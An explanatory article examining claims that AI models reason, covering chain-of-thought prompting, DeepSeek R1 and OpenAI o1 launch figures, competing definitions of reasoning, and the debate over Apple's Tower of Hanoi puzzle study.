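# Claims that AI systems can reason: vague definitions, company announcements and expectations about AGI

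## What does a company claim when it says a model reasons?

AI companies regularly announce that a new system can reason, and many add that it brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer. AGI means an AI system with broad ability at or above human level, but definitions differ on which abilities, which humans and what test. "Reason" has no agreed definition either. Most of these claims concern large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and are hard to judge without knowing roughly what such a program does and how a company gets the numbers it publishes.

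### Predicting text, one piece at a time

A language model estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. A large language model does this with a neural network, which consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the network makes mistakes. Further training makes the model answer questions. To produce an answer, the network still predicts the next word or part of a word, the software adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

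This matters for arithmetic. If the answer is the first thing a model outputs, the whole calculation has to fit into the prediction of that one number. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got round the problem without retraining anything. They changed only the prompt, the text that a user feeds to the model. Their prompt held a solved problem about tennis balls and then a new question: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, so how many does it have? When the solved problem showed only its answer, the model output 27. When the solved problem showed its working, the model output working too:

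23 − 20 = 3, and then 3 + 6 = 9.

That is right. Once the 3 is in the text, the model only has to predict the sum of 3 and 6. Wei and colleagues called the intermediate text a chain of thought. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's largest PaLM model went from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Small models did not improve and often did worse. Two controls suggest that the written steps contributed to the gain, at least in these models. When the prompt led the model to output a row of dots instead of the steps, or to put the steps after the answer, accuracy stayed about the same as without them.

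The worked examples turned out to be optional. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" after the question, which raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. The added sentence did not improve results on common-sense questions.

Both titles mention reasoning, but Wei and colleagues were more careful in their paper's closing discussion. They wrote that a chain of thought resembles human thinking, and they left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

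### Training the steps in

When a prompt improves a model's answers, developers have an obvious reason to train the model to work that way without it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 on 12 September 2024, along with the class of product now called reasoning models. These are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the network so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

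OpenAI named the method and gave few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave many more four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek's researchers took an ordinary language model and had it attempt each problem 16 times. A simple program then checked each attempt for two things, whether the final answer was correct and whether the chain of thought stood between the right markers. The training compared each attempt with the other 15 by the formula

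advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 have the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the network slightly more likely to produce the text of the correct attempts and slightly less likely to produce the text of the wrong ones. The reward doesn't depend on whether the steps are correct, so a chain full of mistakes that happens to end on the right number gets the same reward as a clean derivation.

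This was enough to raise R1-Zero's score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students. Its chains of thought grew far longer during training, although DeepSeek had set no reward for length. The chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added examples in a more human style and a reward for keeping to one language.

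A reasoning model differs from earlier chat models in how its developer trained it and what it outputs first. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found no obvious difference in structure between most reasoning models and the chat models before them. "Reasoning model" is therefore a technical label, and whether the model reasons depends on which of several competing senses of the word one means.

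### The o1 announcement

In its September 2024 post, OpenAI described what its new model does but did not define reasoning. It wrote that the model ["thinks before it answers"](#), meaning that it can produce a long internal chain of thought.

In its post about o1, OpenAI said that training taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one fails. It compared this to a person thinking for a long time about a difficult question. As evidence that reasoning had improved, OpenAI cited scores on what it called "reasoning-heavy" tasks.

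Those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that developers use to compare systems. OpenAI's main ones were the AIME, GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions), and simulated contests on the programming site Codeforces. The post compared o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship, and with o1-preview, the early version customers could use that day.

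| | GPT-4o | o1-preview (released) | o1 (not yet released) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

OpenAI's o1 results were a large advance by any reading, but the scores depend heavily on how one counts. In the opening paragraph of its post, OpenAI placed o1 among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME. Further down, it tied that rank to a score of 13.9 out of 15, which it got by drawing 1,000 attempts per problem and ranking them with a separately trained scoring function. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 11.1.

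OpenAI used the AIME because older tests had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. This had happened to GSM8K, the word problems of 2022. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the gap between the best and fifth-best model on 60 benchmarks with the statistical noise in the scores, and found high or very high saturation on 29. If a test is valid, saturation may mean that the models have mastered the task, but it can also mean only that the test is too small or too coarse to show the differences that remain.

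A score also depends on the software around the model. This software, called the harness, sets the model's tools, its memory between steps and how it handles input; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "scaffolding". Software that picks among a model's attempts can matter just as much. OpenAI entered a specially trained descendant of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. A selection procedure chose which programs to submit, and the model scored 213 points, better than about half the field. Choosing programs at random would have earned about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

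### The parts of a launch

The research post was one of several documents. A launch usually consists of a blog post with a table of scores, a system card, a briefing for reporters, and executives' posts on social media. These have different readers, and some details appear in one but not in others.

In a shorter product post on the same day, OpenAI (2024) reported that GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems in a mathematics qualifying exam and "the reasoning model" solved 83%. These figures match the scores for 64 attempts, but the post did not mention the number of attempts. OpenAI did make clear that the figures were for the next model update. Gizmodo then reported the 83%, and the 89th percentile on Codeforces, as results of o1-preview, the model available at the time. In OpenAI's table, that model scored 56.7% and ranked in the 62nd percentile.

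A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its evaluations and risks. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* covers harmful output, attempts to bypass the safety rules, invented facts and bias, and reports outside testers' findings. In the December 2024 update, OpenAI (2024) also stated that only models with a risk rating of "medium" or lower after safeguards may be released to customers. The card also describes the o1 family as a move from "fast, intuitive thinking" to slower, more deliberate reasoning, but no test in the score table measured this difference.

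According to Futurism's *A Copy Editor's Worst Nightmare*, OpenAI's research lead Jerry Tworek gave an interview to The Verge, whose reporter also saw o1 spend 30 seconds on a puzzle about the ages of a prince and a princess. In remarks quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the o1 models the beginning of a new paradigm, "AI that can do general-purpose complex reasoning". He added that o1 was "still flawed, still limited" and seemed more impressive on first use than later.

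Reporters did not have to use OpenAI's wording. Fortune (2024) wrote that o1 would spend more time "computing the answer", where OpenAI had written "thinking". Business Insider, by contrast, immediately asked how much closer the release brought OpenAI to AGI.

### Three levels of claim

OpenAI's launch of o1 included three kinds of claim. The narrowest was that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, which anyone with the exam, the model and the settings could check. A broader claim was that the models "can reason through complex tasks", a general ability that covers countless tasks nobody has tried. The broadest claims were about a kind of intelligence or a new era. OpenAI wrote that the models think "much like a person would" and represent "a new level of AI capability", and it restarted its model numbering at 1 to mark the change.

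Suppose a company tests a model on 100 railway puzzles, each of which gives a timetable and asks for the fastest route between two towns. The model gets 92 right. The company announces that its model scored 92%, that it can plan, and that the age of machine planners has begun. The test results establish the first claim but not the other two.

Now suppose that the fastest route starts with the next train out in 92 of the 100 puzzles, and with a later express in the other eight. A model that always picks the next train, and then the next connection, could score 92% without comparing any routes. A model that did compare them might also score 92% because of arithmetic mistakes. The company can't tell from the score which model it has. It could find out by testing the model on a hundred new puzzles in which waiting for the express is always faster. The next-train model would get none of them right,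 while the route-comparing model would do about as well as before.

If the model passes the second test, the company has good evidence that it can plan train journeys, and some reason to try it on hospital rotas or building schedules, where success would support a wider claim. Passing does not help prove the claim about an "age of machine planners", because the company has never said what would count as such an age. Before the second test, sceptics also lacked the evidence to say that the model merely took the next train.

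A high benchmark score does not establish that a model is as capable outside the test. David Rein, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, said in the Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that companies' benchmark results "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world", although they are reasonable for comparing one model with another. Many developers also publish a single accuracy figure per benchmark, which does not show the kinds of question a model gets wrong. After reporting that o1 had beaten experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects".

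### Hype and timing

Hype means claims or impressions about a technology that go beyond the evidence available at the time. A claim can therefore be hype and later prove true.

Altman's claim of "general-purpose complex reasoning" for o1 went further than the evidence in September 2024. That evidence was strong for mathematics, programming and science questions. In an early independent trial, described in Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, o1 also did much better than every other language model then on sale. But when OpenAI had people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, they did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

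Later events have made the phrase look more accurate. In 2025 reasoning systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI settled the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. Altman had none of this evidence in 2024. Anyone who declared at the time that a language model would never do original mathematics also went beyond the evidence, and that claim has since proved false.

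## What can "reasoning" mean?

Even with hindsight, Altman's phrase "general-purpose complex reasoning" is hard to judge, because researchers don't agree on what reasoning is. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in fields from language processing to neuroscience what they count as intelligence. Of the 303 respondents, 83% chose reasoning as one of their criteria, and 59% said current language models lack reasoning. Only 29% agreed that those models were intelligent, though the share was about 56% among students and about 23% among senior researchers.

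Researchers answered the questionnaire between November 2024 and January 2025, when o1 was a few months old, and most were academics in Europe and North America. The questionnaire explained "reasoning" in half a line, as logical inference of various kinds. Højer and colleagues concede that the word lacks a clear definition and deserves a separate survey. A researcher who ticked reasoning as something models lack may have meant that they often make logical mistakes, or that they make no inferences at all.

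Technical papers don't define reasoning consistently either. According to *Reasoning About Reasoning* (2025), a review for researchers in human-computer interaction, some papers define it by what a model does and others by excluding tasks that don't count. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Anand, Ramesh and colleagues sorted more than 300 papers into nine types of reasoning and concluded that the word covers a family of behaviours, not one ability. They warn that a better prompt or search tool may raise a model's score without making its reasoning more general.

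### Four senses and the evidence each needs

Most uses of the word fall under one of four senses: task success, stepwise inference, a general procedure, or a product label.

In the loosest sense, a system reasons if it succeeds at tasks that people think require several inferences. *Language and Thought* (2025) uses the word this way and credits large language models with reasoning because they regularly make reasonably good inferences across many domains. Evidence for this kind of reasoning would be good results on new problems, plus some reason to believe that the problems require inference. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a question that doesn't, from the widely used multiple-choice test MMLU. It asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and nobody can work out the answer, "appeal to ignorance", from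 the question. Whether a problem requires inference also depends on how familiar it is, since a model may have to work out the first few school word problems it meets but solve later ones by habit after seeing thousands.

Stepwise inference is a stricter standard because it concerns how the system gets to its answer. Each step must follow from earlier ones, and the steps must produce the conclusion. One dictionary of philosophy defined reasoning as inferring conclusions from statements, but the philosopher Walton objected that this left "inferring" undefined. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) adopts a definition in which an inference uses a rule to connect premises to a conclusion.

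Nwadike and colleagues add a condition that they find in John Locke: a reasoner searches. Starting from a problem x, the system moves through a series of states,

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁),

and stops at the first state that meets a stopping condition. The results so far determine both the next step and when to stop. Someone who has lost a key might check a coat, find a café receipt in the pocket, ring the café and stop there because the waiter has the key. A single run of a language model's network has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take more steps when the problem is harder. A chain of thought gets round this limit, since each run adds text that later runs can use. Merrill and Sabharwal proved, for an idealised version of the transformer (the type of network in most language models), that t steps of intermediate text are enough to simulate any t-step computation.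 The design therefore allows stepwise inference, but whether a particular trained model does it is another matter.

A reader can check whether the written steps are valid, and an experimenter can test whether the answer depends on them. In the chain of thought about the cafeteria's apples, the steps are 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and anyone can redo the sums. To test faithfulness, which is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer, an experimenter could change the result of the first step from 3 to 5 and let the model continue. An answer of 11 would show that the model used the step, while 9 would suggest that it didn't, unless the text that follows corrects the mistake.

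Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, cares more about whether a system can follow a general procedure. He told Quanta Magazine that the goal is for a system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not people call that reasoning. A child who has mastered column addition can add two twelve-digit numbers she has never seen. The evidence for this kind of ability is success on new problems that vary in length, wording and subject.

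A few failures don't settle whether a system can reason. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what a system does on a given occasion. Language models were once notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". The software may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" before the network processes it, so the model has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception rather than thought.

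As a product label, "reasoning" only means that the developer trained the model to produce a long text before its answer. The training record and the output are enough to confirm this. According to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against such names in 1976. He argued that a programmer who calls a loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed that it understands instead of showing it. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

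### Five hard cases

A good student who works through a new algebra problem on paper is reasoning in every sense of the word except its use as a product label. Other cases fit some of the senses but not others.

| | Task success | Stepwise inference | General procedure | Product label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student reciting a memorised proof | Only on that proof | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, in chess | Yes, if search is enough | Yes, in chess | No |
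| Theorem prover | Yes, in formal problems | Yes, unless it must also understand the steps | Yes, in formal problems | No |
| Person who intuits an answer and justifies it later | Yes, if usually right | Not shown by the justification | Only if it works on new cases | No |
| Model that solves a new problem with an unreadable chain of thought | Yes, on that problem | Unknown without further tests | Unknown from one success | Yes |

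The student's proof is valid line by line, but she is reciting it from memory. If her textbook had contained a misprint, she would have repeated it. Valid written steps are therefore not enough to show that the writer inferred each step from the earlier ones.

A chess engine searches through moves and replies, in much the sense that Nwadike and colleagues describe. People who still hesitate to say that it reasons may be relying on something like Paul Boghossian's account, one of three that *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) sets out. For Boghossian, a person makes an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. A theorem prover, a program that derives theorems by formal rules, presumably doesn't take its premises to support its conclusions. On this account it would not be reasoning even though all its steps are valid, so being logical isn't sufficient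 for reasoning.

The other two accounts have weaker requirements. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum count a move between mental states as an inference if a formal rule built into the mind links the states by their structure, even if the thinker doesn't endorse the move. Cameron Buckner requires even less. In his example, a group of lions has learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes can't kick. A lioness who judges a new scene by its similarity to earlier ones is making an inference in Buckner's sense. Critics of language models call something very similar pattern matching, so two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it infers.

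A doctor who recognises appendicitis at a glance may write down excellent reasons afterwards, but those reasons didn't produce the diagnosis. Her notes are therefore poor evidence of how she reached it, though her record with new patients is still evidence of her skill. The same could be true of a model, even if its chain of thought reads like a textbook.

A model may be reasoning even when people can't read its chain of thought. Nwadike and colleagues mention Stephen Hawking, whose loss of speech made it harder for others to follow his reasoning but didn't make the reasoning worse. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought and still solved hard problems. If a problem is new, the model can't have recited a stored solution, but finding out what the chain contributed requires experiments on it.

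### The argument that language models do not reason

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that the usual definitions don't fit what transformers compute. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Standard definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way.
2. A language model is a Markov kernel, a function that takes the current text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word).
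3. Training fits these probabilities to a body of text and doesn't enforce any logical rules.
4. In practice, language models often violate logical consistency.
5. So they do not reason in the standard sense, and "inference", as statisticians use the word for generalising from data, describes them better.

The definitions of reasoning are loose. Højer quotes a survey by Huang and Chang that includes an informal kind, based on "intuition, experience, and common sense". *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) also includes intuitive judgments driven by biases. Højer reasonably takes this variety as a sign that nobody knows what the word means, but a vague definition can't exclude language models. Mistakes don't show that there was no reasoning either. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a teacher who marks an inference as incorrect doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference.

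The claim about Markov kernels is true, but it excludes very little. It means that the probabilities for the next token depend only on the text in the model's context, the stretch of text that it can process at once. No table could list what usually follows each possible text, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of just 1,000, there are about 10^4,699 of them. The network has to calculate the probabilities, and the Markov description doesn't specify how. A program that always printed the next line of a valid proof would also be a Markov kernel. A Markov process has no memory beyond its current state, but a language model's state includes its chain of thought.

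A human brain can be described in a similar way. At the level of neurons, it is a physical system whose present state and inputs determine what is likely to happen next, and that description contains no rules of logic. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of argument the "Redescription Fallacy". The same argument would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings. A critic would have to show that next-token prediction cannot implement reasoning, and describing the machine in simpler terms doesn't show that. Grzankowski and colleagues say that critics must either accept that the argument also debunks human minds or explain why it works only against machines. Højer could reply that people can deliberately follow a rule and check their work. But we know this from watching and questioning people,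 so observations of what models do should count as well.

Højer is right that ordinary training rewards likely text, not valid argument, but a model can still learn something that its training doesn't enforce. Grzankowski and colleagues note that predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a logic exercise, and the training text contains many such exercises. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) raises a stronger objection. Models learn from finished papers and published code, which don't record the work that led to them, so more text of this kind can't teach the process. This is a good objection to training on text alone, but in reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for dropping a bad idea whenever that leads to the right answer. However, the reward DeepSeek used for R1-Zero did nothing to ensure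 that the steps were valid.

This leaves logical consistency, which is a matter for experiments, and Højer proposes a useful way to measure it. Let κ(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to continuation y after text x. A change t that preserves the logic of the text should hardly affect these probabilities:

distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε.

Suppose a prompt states that all whales are mammals and that Moby is a whale, then ends with "So Moby is a". A model gives "mammal" a probability of 97% and "fish" 3%. With the order of the premises swapped, it gives 90% and 10%. Højer's distance between the two results is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.07 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.07, and would be 0 for a perfectly consistent reasoner. He also measures how far the probability of the valid conclusion falls short of 1, which is 0.10 in the worse case.

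In Højer's view, these numbers would measure only how stable the model's probabilities are. But stability under irrelevant changes is a large part of applying a general procedure. If a model had near-zero values on thousands of varied problems, there would be good grounds for saying that it reasons in that sense.

Perfect consistency is too high a standard for reasoning, since theorem provers would meet it but people would not. Many people, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. People also commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. It makes more sense to ask how often a model makes mistakes and on what kinds of problem.

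Højer's criticism of how researchers use the word "reasoning" is more convincing than his argument from Markov kernels. He traces how they moved from observing that a model's output looks like worked steps to claiming that the model reasons. But his replacement word, "inference", has problems too, because in machine learning it also means running a trained model, and philosophers use it for the mental act in dispute.

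### Only association?

Gottlieb and colleagues reach a related conclusion without relying on a low-level description. They ask what it takes to change the way one thought leads to another. Someone who vomited after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it for years. Learning that the fish had been poisoned doesn't help, but harmless exposure or a new, pleasant association might. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that developers change language models in these same ways, because more training text weakens old links and low ratings discourage unwanted ones. They conclude that language models, if they think at all, probably only associate.

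Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a model doesn't acquire beliefs from a conversation, even when it changes its answers. For example, a user can tell a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, and the model stops calling it the capital of Texas. But they say the chat doesn't alter the strengths of the network's connections, where they think a belief would have to be stored. Without that belief, the model can't make the user's reason its own.

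The argument depends heavily on this step, which is doubtful. A person with severe amnesia may change her mind for a good reason during a conversation she forgets within minutes. If the text in a model's context can function as a short-lived belief, then the user has given the model a reason and the model has responded to it. Gottlieb and colleagues also grant that learning a pattern within a prompt doesn't look much like association. For example, a model told that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9.

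### Explanations that look like abduction

Much everyday reasoning is abductive, meaning it goes from an observation to a possible cause. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn supposes it rained. Inference to the best explanation also compares possible causes, such as rain and a sprinkler. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models only seem to reason in this way. It describes a "stochastic core", which produces probable text, and an "abductive appearance", which comes from training on people's explanations.

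In one of their illustrations, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick engine oil, and adds that the battery is the most likely cause "based on your description". The user hasn't described anything, and the phrase appears only because such answers tend to end that way.

The example shows that a text can have the form of a comparison when there was little to compare, but models might still compare explanations in other cases. One could test this by telling the model that the headlights are bright and the engine turns over briskly, which makes a weak battery less likely. If the model switched to a better explanation across many such changes, including unusual ones, it would be weighing evidence in at least the task-success sense. Floridi and colleagues expect models to falter on truly unfamiliar cases. They add that hidden chains of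 thought don't change their conclusion, because models produce those by predicting tokens too. But predicting tokens might be how a model carries out the comparison, so this point has the same gap as the Markov argument.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, holds a similar view but presents it as a hypothesis. He told Quanta Magazine that models perform "approximate retrieval", which is somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. The intermediate text helps roughly as muttering to yourself can jog your memory. He doesn't deny that the models work, and he called OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem a sign of "wondrous times". The word "retrieval" fits that success poorly, because nobody had solved the problem before and the model can't have retrieved the solution whole. It must have put known pieces together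 in a new way, and the more pieces it has to combine in the right order, the harder this is to distinguish from stepwise inference.

### Does the process matter?

One response is to set aside the definition of "reasoning". Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do. OpenAI sells these models, but university researchers have argued along similar lines. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) points out that people often learn to reason by copying others and use methods whose principles they don't understand. Kempt and Lavie say a model that imitates thinking aloud, tests the result and corrects itself is doing a kind of reasoning, though a brittle one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that whether models truly reason depends on whether one views reasoning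 as a functional process.

Kempt and Lavie's definition of reasoning still depends partly on process. They define it as solving problems or producing new information "by virtue of one's own intellectual capacity". The quoted words are needed to exclude a student who has memorised a proof, whose exam paper may be identical to that of a student who understands it. To tell the two apart, an examiner has to set other problems or find out how each student produced the answer.

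Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that users want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust a system even when its answers are hard to verify. She accepts that how a system reaches its answers can matter less in some fields. Biologists use AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, even though nobody fully understands the statistical associations it relies on.

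A computer can check a formal proof, whether a person or a model wrote it. It's harder to check a model's advice that a bridge can go another ten years without repairs. The engineers need grounds to expect that the model's past success will carry over to this bridge, such as a long record with similar bridges. If the bridge is unlike any in the record, they need to know more about how the model reached its answer. A model that calculates the loads is more likely to handle an unusual design than one that relies on the bridge's resemblance to others.

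## What have tests of reasoning models shown?

A model that calculates and a model that relies on resemblance to problems it has seen can get the same score on familiar problems. Their scores should differ on larger problems of the same kind, because someone who has mastered a procedure can apply it to problems of any size. Researchers at Apple designed an experiment based on this idea in June 2025, and people in the field were still arguing about the experiment in 2026.

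### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that come in many sizes. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom, and the player has to move the stack to the third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never go on top of a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

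M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023, but the method stays the same. In the other puzzles, the model had to swap two groups of checkers along a row, rearrange stacks of blocks, or get actors and their agents across a river. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

The main comparison was between models with and without a long chain of thought. It used two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, along with DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could output up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used less text. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi,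 the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In the river puzzle, it mostly collapsed at three pairs of people, which takes only 11 crossings. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the chains of thought got shorter, even though the models had plenty of tokens left.

The most damaging result came from a variation in which Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This is direct evidence about reasoning in the sense of following a general procedure, but much weaker evidence about reasoning in the other senses. A model that makes a hundred legal moves and then an illegal one has done quite a lot right, and failure at one long puzzle doesn't show that a model fails at other problems that need inference.

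The paper's title suggested a broader conclusion than its tests could support. The abstract describes a "complete accuracy collapse", but the section on limitations describes the puzzles as a "narrow slice of reasoning tasks". The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the paper, and some critics took it as proof that these models can't reason at all, which tests on four puzzles could not have shown.

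### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared on 10 June 2025. Lawsen credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. His most serious objection was that some of the river puzzles had no solution, and the models had received a zero for failing to solve them. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three without breaking the rule. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version of their paper, but pointed out that the models had mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

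Lawsen also argued that the models were reaching their output limit. He estimated about 10 tokens per move, or roughly 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens for the final list of moves with n disks. A list for 12 disks would take 40,950 tokens and fit within the 64,000-token limit, but a list for 13 would take 81,910. The revised version of Apple's paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. However, the collapse came at around eight disks, where the list needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledged that this was well below the limit. He suggested that the models stop early to keep their answers short, and cited an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some missing answers, but it doesn't explain illegal moves, and with eight disks the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255.

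His third objection concerned the form of the answer. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He admitted that he had run too few trials for firm statistics. The result is also hard to interpret, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could have memorized the program. Shojaee and colleagues compared a model using tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. The comparison is fair if the question is what the model can do unaided, but writing a program is sensible if someone only needs the puzzle solved.

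Lawsen therefore also claimed too much. He concluded that the collapse mainly reflected the design of the experiment, but he had shown this for the impossible crossings and the largest towers, not for the tower of eight disks.

A month later, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection about length in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position it had reached. If long answers were the whole problem, the failures should have disappeared, but the model still began to struggle at around eight disks. Two copies working in dialogue began to struggle at four disks, often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

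Results on the river puzzle were very different. When tested only on solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro got as many as 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. That takes 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings and never separates an actor from the right agent. The model had far more trouble with four or five pairs in a boat that holds three, where few sequences of crossings work, so the length of a solution is a poor guide to how hard it is to find.

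### Small slips or a missing method?

A sudden collapse looks like the failure of someone who never had a method. It is also what a small, constant rate of mistakes would produce. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution with L moves is pᴸ. For the Tower of Hanoi this gives:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions with 1 slip per 100 moves | Perfect solutions with 1 slip per 1,000 moves |
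|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model with the higher slip rate would do fairly well at five disks and almost always fail at eight, even with the same method. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation. In the test, a model had to give the first moves for ten disks, labelled in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy fell as the list of moves got longer, and the decline fitted a formula for small random errors that add up. The paper presents this as evidence that the collapse isn't a failure of reasoning.

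Shojaee and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. Software normally picks each token partly at random, so a model may fail through bad luck. They turned this randomness off for R1, and the model still collapsed at eight disks. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though the network's own calculations could still go slightly wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are harder to reconcile with the error formula. It made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, whereas a constant slip rate would put the first mistake at about the same place in both. The slips are probably both real and more frequent in unfamiliar cases.

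The same arithmetic weakens the conclusion of a larger study from April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, three of them from Apple's set. They assumed that performance would decline gradually if a model was really reasoning algorithmically, and that a sudden collapse would point to pattern matching. But they also give the formula pᴸ, which predicts a sharp collapse for a reasoner that makes errors at a constant rate.

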